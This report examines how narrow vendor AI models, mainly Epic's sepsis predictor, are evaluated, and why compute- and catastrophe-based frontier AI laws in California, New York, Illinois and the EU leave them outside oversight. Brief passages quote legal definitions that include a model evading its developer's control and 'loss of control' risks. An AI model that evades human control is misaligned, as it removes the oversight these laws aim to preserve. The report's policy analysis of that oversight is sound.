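# Oversight gaps for narrow proprietary AI models outside frontier AI governance

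## Narrow vendor models and how their accuracy is measured

A narrow AI model performs one task, such as estimating the chance that a hospital patient will develop sepsis, that a borrower will miss payments or that an applicant will suit a job. Software companies build many such models and license them to hospitals, insurers, lenders and employers, which use the output in decisions about individual people. Frontier AI laws and voluntary commitments cover general-purpose models near the limit of current capability, which the law usually identifies by the amount of computation used to train them. Narrow models generally need only a tiny fraction of that computation, so they fall outside those rules, however serious the consequences of their output. Lawmakers, researchers and vendors disagree about whether this is a problem, and the disagreement depends largely on how well narrow models work.

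Sepsis prediction is an unusually well-documented case. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that follows a disordered response to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality, so hospitals want a warning before the signs become obvious. Many get one from Epic Systems, a health-records company that holds about 41% of the inpatient market, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals ran the second version of Epic's sepsis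 model, and more than 100 organizations still ran the first.

### What "narrow", "proprietary" and "consequential" mean

"Narrow" describes a model's purpose, whatever its size or method. Most of these models are modest statistical models that developers fit to tables of past records, but some now contain a general-purpose model. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) lists a sepsis predictor called COMPOSER-LLM that takes some of its inputs from a large language model. It is still narrow because it predicts only sepsis.

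A model is proprietary when the company that sells or licenses it keeps its weights (the numbers set during training), code or training data private. The secrecy is often partial. Epic, for example, gives its customers full details of how it developed the sepsis model, and hospital researchers have published the model's general type and the kinds of data it uses. But people outside customer hospitals cannot just download the model and test it.

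A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's health care, job, credit, housing or benefits. Colorado has written a version of this idea into law with SB 26-189, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the fields it covers: employment, housing, lending and financial services, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. An automated tool need only "materially influence" the outcome, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), describes special accommodations for organizations covered by the federal health-privacy law HIPAA and for medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A sepsis predictor can therefore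 influence consequential decisions without falling fully under the statute.

Whether a model is consequential depends on how it is used. The same sepsis score is consequential when it prompts a nurse to act, but not when a researcher computes it years later from old records.

Five parties are involved with a narrow vendor model, and each has different information about it. In medicine, the developer knows how it built the model but does not treat the patients. The hospital that buys the model has the patients' outcomes but rarely the weights. The staff member who receives the output may know only that a score crossed a threshold. The patient takes no part in the purchase. The regulator, which for medical devices is the FDA, depends largely on what the developer submits, and has a submission to examine only where the law requires one. Lending and hiring involve the same five roles, but the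 buyer is a bank or an employer and the regulators are different agencies.

### From patient record to alert

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough. The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses her temperature, pulse, blood pressure and white-cell count, along with her age, diagnoses, earlier visits, nursing assessments, medications and procedures. Every 15 minutes, the software computes a new score for her between 0 and 100. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that Epic started with 900 candidate variables and arrived at a model with 66 features.

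The score triggers an action only when it reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Epic recommended 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2, and 6 for version 1. Hospitals also choose what happens when a score reaches the threshold. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 at two sites in Houston. There, a pop-up interrupted a physician or nurse who opened the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more. Staff got no warning unless one of them opened the chart.

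The clinician may then examine the woman, order blood cultures and a lactate test, and start antibiotics and fluids, or may dismiss the alert. Software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient but leaves the decision to them is called clinical decision support. Many hospitals also mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first. This interrupts staff less often, but an early false alarm can block the warning that would have come just before the patient fell ill.

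The clinician's orders go back into the record, which complicates any test of the model. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a physician already suspected an infection.

### The two types of model

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is a penalized logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the products and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A fast pulse might add 0.4 to the sum and a high white-cell count 0.7. When the developer fits the coefficients to data from past patients, the penalty counts against large ones, so an input keeps a large coefficient only where the data strongly support it. This limits overfitting, in which a model captures random noise in its development data and then predicts badly on new patients. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), one of whom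 worked at Epic, report in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* that Epic fitted version 1 to data from three health systems. The coefficients were the same at every hospital.

Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the lactate above 2? is the patient over 65?) that ends in a number. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on. The model's output is the sum of all the trees. The method readily captures combinations, so a fast pulse can count for more when blood pressure is low. In a plain regression, a fast pulse adds the same amount for everyone unless the developer adds the combination by hand.

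Epic also lets hospitals retrain version 2 on their own records. This step, known as localization, makes the hospital a part-developer of the product it buys. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, retrained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters, while Epic set the model's structure, inputs and training settings.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the problem of rare conditions

Suppose that 1,000 invented patients pass through a hospital, that 50 of them develop sepsis, and that the model sorts them as follows.

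| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged: 855 of 950, or 90%. Both figures sound good. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it is what matters to the nurse looking at an alert. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%. (Some studies write "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for PPV.)

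The three are tied together by prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all patients who have sepsis and get a flag. The denominator adds the share who get a flag without having sepsis. With the invented numbers, PPV = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135, or about 0.30. Most flags are false because the small error rate applies to a much larger group, the 95% of patients without sepsis. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true flags and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 7%.

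AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not reflect how rare a condition is. It is the probability that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 50 patients with sepsis and the 950 without form 47,500 pairs, and AUROC is the proportion that the model ranks correctly. Because each pair contains one case and one non-case, it makes no difference that non-cases outnumber cases by 19 to 1. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the model in the table has an AUROC of about 0.93, yet more than two thirds of its alerts are false. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap at three Massachusetts hospitals, where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis and Epic's version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 but a PPV of 14.5%.

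A hospital can raise the PPV by setting a higher threshold. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that cuts sensitivity to 60% raises specificity to about 97%. The hospital then gets 30 true alerts and about 29 false ones, but misses 20 patients with sepsis instead of 10.

Choosing the better of these settings is a medical question. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning for ovarian tumors. Surgeons often choose the more extensive operation once the risk of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. By the same logic, a PPV of 30% may be tolerable for a sepsis alert if the response is a two-minute bedside check, but much less so if it is a course of antibiotics. The paper concludes that no AUROC value marks a model as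 useful.

How well a warning system works also depends on staff time. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) analyzed records from 85,160 patient encounters at NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system that was considering Epic's score for its alerts. It found that the best alert thresholds account for how many alerts staff can handle, and that a model with a higher AUROC can produce a less effective warning system.

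### What counts as a case, and what counts as a prediction

Published accuracy figures also depend on how sepsis is defined, which a headline number does not show. No single laboratory test exists for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of them. Positive predictive value (PPV) depends on prevalence, so changing the definition changes the PPV even if the model's scores stay the same.

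The other is the unit of counting. A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces 960 scores over a ten-day stay. An evaluator can check once per stay whether the model ever raised a flag in time, or check for each score whether sepsis followed within a set period, such as eight hours. The per-stay method commonly compares a sepsis patient's highest score before onset with another patient's highest score from the whole stay, which requires knowing afterwards who developed sepsis and when. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this overstates the model's accuracy; in their data the AUROC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction. The per-prediction method is closer to what a clinician experiences, though its results depend on the time window the evaluator picks.

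### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the condition. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it uses only the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC.

Poor calibration can do serious practical harm. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart-disease risk with nearly identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. With a 20% risk as the cutoff for treatment, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the second, which overestimated risk, would select 206. Epic's version 2 score is not a probability, so a clinician who reads a score of 60 as a 60% risk will be misled.

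### Why a vendor's test may not carry over

Vendors usually report how a model performed at the sites that supplied its training data. Internal validation tests a model on patients from that same population. External validation uses patients from outside the development sites, and local validation uses patients of the institution that will run the model. Performance often drops from internal to external validation. Patel and colleagues pooled outside studies of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model and found lower accuracy than Epic had reported.

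The model's AUROC varies between hospitals partly because their patients differ. Ostermayer and colleagues' patients in Houston were 59% Hispanic and 26% Black, most likely a very different group from the one Epic used to develop version 1. When patients are similarly sick, as in an intensive care unit, their scores bunch together and the model has more trouble ranking them. AUROC therefore depends on the mix of patients, even though it does not depend on how common sepsis is.

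Measurements and routines also vary, and a model can pick up on the routine instead of the disease. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When its evaluators matched patients on age, pain and similar traits, as well as on the scanner used and the urgency of the order, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Similarly, version 2 of one sepsis model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, so a hospital with a slow laboratory gets less out of the same software.

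Thresholds also transfer poorly between health systems. Wong and colleagues found the score at which version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases in each of four systems that had each tuned the model to their own patients. The score was 14 at one system and 37 at another. A common threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at the first and produced extra false alarms at the second.

Even a sound local test goes out of date. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, predicted 5.6% mortality in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 the prediction had risen to 7.6% and actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Using a model can also distort the data used to measure its accuracy. If a sepsis alert leads to antibiotics that stop an infection in time, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. If it leads a doctor to order cultures and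 antibiotics for a patient who did not need them, the false alarm may be counted as a success, because researchers use those orders to help identify sepsis in the records.

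## Which models frontier AI rules cover

Whether a frontier AI law applies to a sepsis predictor depends on what kind of model it is, how much computation its training took, how much its developer earns and what sort of disaster it could help cause, not on how many sepsis cases it misses. Binding laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union apply versions of these tests. Six companies also made voluntary promises in a White House accord of September 2026.

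### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first state to act, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text appears in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data) or other material modification by the developer.

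Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The harm the act addresses is "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

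- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It need not include accuracy figures. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a catastrophe of the kind just defined, and a loss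 of control or theft of model weights that kills or injures someone.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they test for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they protect model weights and how they manage risks from using the models internally. They must review the framework every year, publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

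New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes the amended act as close to California's in many respects. The amendment, New York State Senate bill S. 8828, repeats California's foundation-model test, 10^26 figure and definition of catastrophic risk. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million.

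New York is stricter than California on some points. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the program. Only the attorney general can sue for violations of the transparency and reporting duties, so injured people have no claim under the act. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Registration has already opened, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

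Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same core template as the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an outside audit. The engrossed bill, an earlier stage of the enacted text published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to register from January 2027 and to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

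New York may put heavier duties on developers of large models. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a compute threshold ten times lower. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Article 51, such a model is classed as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that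 its model does not belong in the class.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII set no minimum revenue. They include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The EU's definition of harm is also wider than the American one and sets no minimum number of deaths. Systemic risk means a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effect must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain. A biased or inaccurate medical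 model can damage both public health and fundamental rights, but this counts as a systemic risk only if it arises from a general-purpose model's most advanced capabilities.

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

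Independent experts delivered a Code of Practice to the Commission in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties it helps providers meet are binding, so a company that declines to sign must show compliance another way. The code requires signatories to address four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In practice, this list brings the EU's rules closer to the American definition of catastrophe than the Act's wording suggests.

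### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers the companies that signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on September 29, 2026. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The article mentions no compute threshold, revenue floor or numerical definition of catastrophe in the accord. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", and the risks it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into technical systems in unintended ways.

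The signatories promised four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team then tests whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On December 3 the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals in the agreement, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls a "nonbinding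 accord". Companies face no fine for missing these deadlines. They are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Voluntary commitments can become legally binding. The major developers were already publishing frontier AI frameworks by choice, according to SB 53's findings, when the act made the practice compulsory. New York can also penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a safeguard that the company chose for itself becomes enforceable once it is in the framework.

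| | Legal force | Compute figure | Revenue floor | Harm addressed | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | More than 10^26 | $500 million for the fuller duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Transparency report, incident reports in 15 days; framework for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Same | Same | As California, with reports in 72 hours and registration |
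| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | More than 10^26 | Same | Same | As New York, with annual outside audits |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Binding; Commission fines since August 2026 | More than 10^25 (presumption) | None | Large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose capabilities | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None reported | None reported | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking | Internal controls, internal and outside checks, board oversight |

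### How much computation a small model needs

Training the model behind a typical risk score takes far less computation than these figures, as rough arithmetic shows. During training, software runs the model on past records, measures the errors and adjusts the weights. The total computation is roughly the number of operations per record, times the number of records, times the number of passes through the data.

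Take a logistic regression with 100 inputs, fitted to 1 million patient records in 1,000 passes. The multiplications and additions take about 200 operations per record, and working out how to adjust the coefficients takes about 200 more. The S-shaped curve adds only a few, so:

400 × 10^6 × 10^3 = 4 × 10^11 operations

A developer would probably fit the model many times to choose the penalty on large coefficients. Fitting it 100 times would take 4 × 10^13 operations, which a laptop performing 100 billion operations a second would finish in about seven minutes.

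The gradient-boosted trees in version 2 of Epic's sepsis model take about the same amount of compute to train. For a retraining like Mass General Brigham's, with 66 features and 250,000 encounters, this estimate assumes 40 rows of data per encounter, or 10 million in all, and 1,000 trees, each six levels deep. At every level, the software reads each feature of each row and updates two running totals, so one fit takes 10^7 × 66 × 6 × 1,000 × 2, or about 8 × 10^12, operations.

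An image classifier needs far more. ResNet-50, a widely used image network from 2015, performs about 4 billion multiplications and as many additions to process one small picture, or 8 × 10^9 operations. Calculating the adjustments to its weights costs roughly twice as much again, which brings one training step to about 2.4 × 10^10 operations per picture. Suppose that a developer first trains the network on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million labeled photographs, for 90 passes, and then on 100,000 chest X-rays for 100 passes:

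2.4 × 10^10 × (1.28 × 10^6 × 90 + 10^5 × 100) ≈ 3 × 10^18 operations

| Model | Estimated training operations | How many times larger 10^25 is | How many times larger 10^26 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 fits | 4 × 10^13 | 250 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Gradient-boosted trees, one fit | 8 × 10^12 | about 1 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| Small image classifier | 3 × 10^18 | about 3 million | about 33 million |

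These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even if the image classifier's estimate were 1,000 times too low, the model would still be more than 3,000 times below the EU's figure. It would also be well below 10^23 operations, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines use as one indication that a model is general-purpose.

### The other filters

Lowering the compute threshold in California's SB 53 would not bring narrow models under the act, because a frontier model must also be a foundation model. Even if the state removed the 10^26 requirement entirely, a sepsis predictor would not qualify, since it is trained on medical records, outputs a single score and cannot be adapted to tasks such as writing contracts or translating letters. The scheduled updates to the act would not change this. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise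 the definitions, but the definition of "frontier model" is meant to cover foundation models at the frontier.

If the foundation-model test were also removed, the revenue floor would divide vendors by size. A start-up that sells one hospital algorithm and earns $20 million a year would have to produce the basic transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework. Epic, whose annual revenue is billions of dollars, would have to meet all the requirements.

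Even then, Epic's framework would have almost nothing to cover, because of how the act defines catastrophic risk. A sepsis predictor could fail to flag patients across hundreds of hospitals and so contribute to 200 deaths in a year. That total is four times the act's figure of 50, but the figure applies to a single incident, and each patient would die separately. The model would also not have helped anyone build a weapon, committed what would be a crime for a human, or escaped anyone's control. The same definition would exclude a credit model that wrongly turned down a million applicants.

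The EU's rules have the same structure. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations because of its reach, but only if the model is general-purpose. A narrow predictor with 10,000 business customers would meet the reach criterion, but the Commission could not designate it. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems do cover some narrow models, based on their use.

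The exclusion is deliberate, at least in California, where the legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that smaller companies' foundation models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The findings do not mention narrow models, even as a future concern. The statutes leave little doubt about which models they cover, though supporters and critics of compute thresholds disagree about whether lawmakers drew the line in the right place.

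### A hospital tool built on a frontier model

Some narrow products use a frontier model, and frontier AI rules cover only that part of the product. For example, a hypothetical vendor sells software for writing discharge summaries. The software sends a patient's notes over the internet to a frontier model, with instructions to produce a one-page summary, and then displays the result for a physician to sign. A large frontier developer trained the model. The vendor has 40 employees and has not trained any models.

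SB 53 requires the base developer to publish its framework and a transparency report that states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. If the developer's terms forbid medical use without a physician's review, the report must include that restriction. The act does not require the vendor or the hospital to follow it, so enforcement depends on the contract.

Suppose the summary omits a penicillin allergy, the physician signs it without noticing, and the patient dies after another clinic prescribes the drug. One death is far below the act's figure of 50, and the omission involves none of the listed kinds of conduct. Nor is it a loss of control or a theft of weights, so the base developer has no critical safety incident to report. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software when the model did not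 materially contribute. New York and Illinois use the same wording. This exclusion would apply if the fault lay in the vendor's own code, which might have cut off the end of the patient's notes before sending them.

The vendor could fine-tune the model on clinical notes without becoming a frontier developer. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of notes would take about 6 × 10^19 operations. Under SB 53, a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the 10^26 test. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations,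 a third is about 3.3 × 10^24, more than 50,000 times what the vendor would use.

The EU AI Act would require somewhat more of the base developer in this case. The developer must give the vendor documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, which SB 53 does not require. Under the Act, a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one person's death is also a serious incident. If the base model has systemic risk and caused the omission, its provider could therefore have to report the death to the Commission's AI Office.

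When the developer releases a substantially modified version of the base model, SB 53 requires it to publish a new transparency report on its website. The law does not require notice to the vendor's customers or a test on discharge summaries. A hospital that checked the tool against its own patients' records in March may be using a different model by June, and its earlier results may no longer hold.

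## The case for regulating by consequence instead of compute

Some critics of frontier AI laws object to compute thresholds because they think oversight should depend on how a model's output affects people, and that training compute is a poor guide to this. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares heavy pickup trucks driven carefully down a city street at 10 miles an hour with small cars driven by teenagers at 90. The trucks are more powerful but the small cars are more dangerous, and both must obey the same speed limit. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models, argues that a model that searches a historical archive poses very different risks from a similar model that summarizes hospital patients' notes.

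The full argument for a consequence test has five parts:

1. Models far below the compute thresholds already harm people.
2. A vendor sells the same model to many customers, so one error repeats at each of them.
3. The people affected cannot see the model or contest its output.
4. Lawmakers' attention and regulators' staff are limited, so a focus on frontier models comes at the expense of other oversight.
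5. Oversight should therefore follow the decision that a model affects.

Evidence could support or undermine the first four claims. The conclusion also requires a judgment about priorities, since someone could accept all four and still prefer to leave narrow models to existing medical, lending and employment regulators.

### Harm below the thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, wrote an early and detailed critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). It examined the EU AI Act and a White House executive order that President Trump later revoked. No model then in use met the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, and only a handful would meet the EU's 10^25. Hooker concluded that the thresholds addressed hypothetical future models and neglected the ones people were already using. Larger models produce more toxic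 text and leak more memorized data, but she noted that both problems appear in models trained with far less compute than either threshold.

The claim that no models exceed the compute thresholds is out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26.

Much of Hooker's other evidence concerns small general-purpose models that are becoming more capable. On one public leaderboard, the best scores from models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Developers can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute by letting it compute for longer when it answers. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this could break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. These are good reasons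 to doubt that a threshold will catch every powerful general-purpose model, but a legislature could fix both problems and sepsis predictors would still be exempt.

Frazier and Reddie address narrow uses more directly. They argue that small models in sensitive settings can do as much harm as large general-purpose ones, or more. Their example is a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals and then used to analyze records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, where the language and clinical setting differ. It is well established that models can perform worse on data unlike their training data, which is also why a vendor's test may not carry over to a new hospital. But Frazier and Reddie do not estimate how many people such models injure, so they better support the claim that small models can cause harm than the claim that the harm is comparable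 to that of large models.

Measuring the harm from narrow models takes more than an accuracy audit. An audit of a sepsis predictor can show how many cases it missed, but a miss harms a patient only if the staff would have acted sooner without the model. If clinicians ignore the alerts, a bad model may cause no injuries. Better evidence would come from comparing deaths and treatment delays before and after hospitals switch a model on, with similar hospitals that did not use it as a control. The catastrophes that frontier laws address can't be measured this way because they have not happened. The case for regulating by consequence requires only that models below the compute thresholds cause enough harm to justify some oversight, not that they cause more harm than frontier models might.

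### One model, many customers

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used the same coefficients at every hospital, so a flaw in them reached every customer. Computer scientists call this dependence on a shared model algorithmic monoculture. Its effects differ between lending and medicine.

Suppose that 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and that each lender's model wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the lenders use separate models whose errors are unrelated, the chance that all three reject the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so 100 people get no loan. If all three use the same model with the same cutoff, they reject the same 10,000 people, and none of them gets a loan. Both cases produce 30,000 wrong rejections, but separate models spread them across 27,100 people, nearly all of whom get a loan from another lender. Real lenders probably fall somewhere in between, since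 even competing vendors train on similar credit records.

A sepsis patient is in one hospital at a time, so the model used at another hospital makes little difference to her. When hospitals share a model, though, a single failure can affect all of them. Suppose that any vendor's product has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If 100 hospitals buy from 100 different vendors, about five get a flawed product. If they all buy from one vendor, there is a 95% chance that none does and a 5% chance that all 100 do. The average is five in both cases, so sharing a model doesn't by itself raise the expected harm.

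Checking a product is more worthwhile when many hospitals use it. A reviewer who finds a flaw in one vendor's product used by 100 hospitals protects all of them at once, while 100 separate products would need 100 reviews. This is a strong reason to put some of the duty on the vendor, even if its model is no worse than its rivals'.

Two hospitals using Epic's model may miss different patients, because hospitals choose their own thresholds and can retrain version 2 on their own records. But Epic still chooses the model's structure and inputs, and a mistake in those would probably survive retraining. Researchers could measure how often errors repeat by running several hospitals' versions on the same records and counting how often they miss the same cases. For lending, researchers would need to follow applicants from one lender to the next.

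### Whether people can see and contest a model

Legislators have started to address the lack of notice. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum survey, counts eight state laws and regulations from 2025 that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or are subject to its decisions. New Jersey's draft privacy rules would also require companies to disclose the categories of data they use, the types of decision involved and any evaluations for accuracy or bias, and to let people opt out.

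Giving people notice helps most when the error is in their own records. A loan applicant who learns that the lender has the wrong income for her can ask for a correction. She cannot tell from her own rejection whether the model turns down people like her too often, because finding out requires data on thousands of applications and their outcomes. A patient whose sepsis a model missed has even less recourse, because an appeal is useless by the time anyone notices the error.

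This part of the argument therefore supports giving test data to a regulator or an independent researcher, as well as notifying individuals. It does not show that models are worse than people in this respect, since patients cannot inspect a physician's reasoning either. Surveys could measure how many people know that a model scored them, and agencies could publish how many people challenge a decision and how many succeed.

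### Whether frontier rules crowd out other oversight

Cohere's paper warns that compute thresholds could divert safety staff from present risks to hypothetical ones. A 2023 Noema essay similarly predicts that talk of human extinction could divert regulators, and an article in Scientific American accuses AI companies' research reports of misdirecting "regulatory attention". Testing these causal claims means asking what would have happened without the focus on frontier models.

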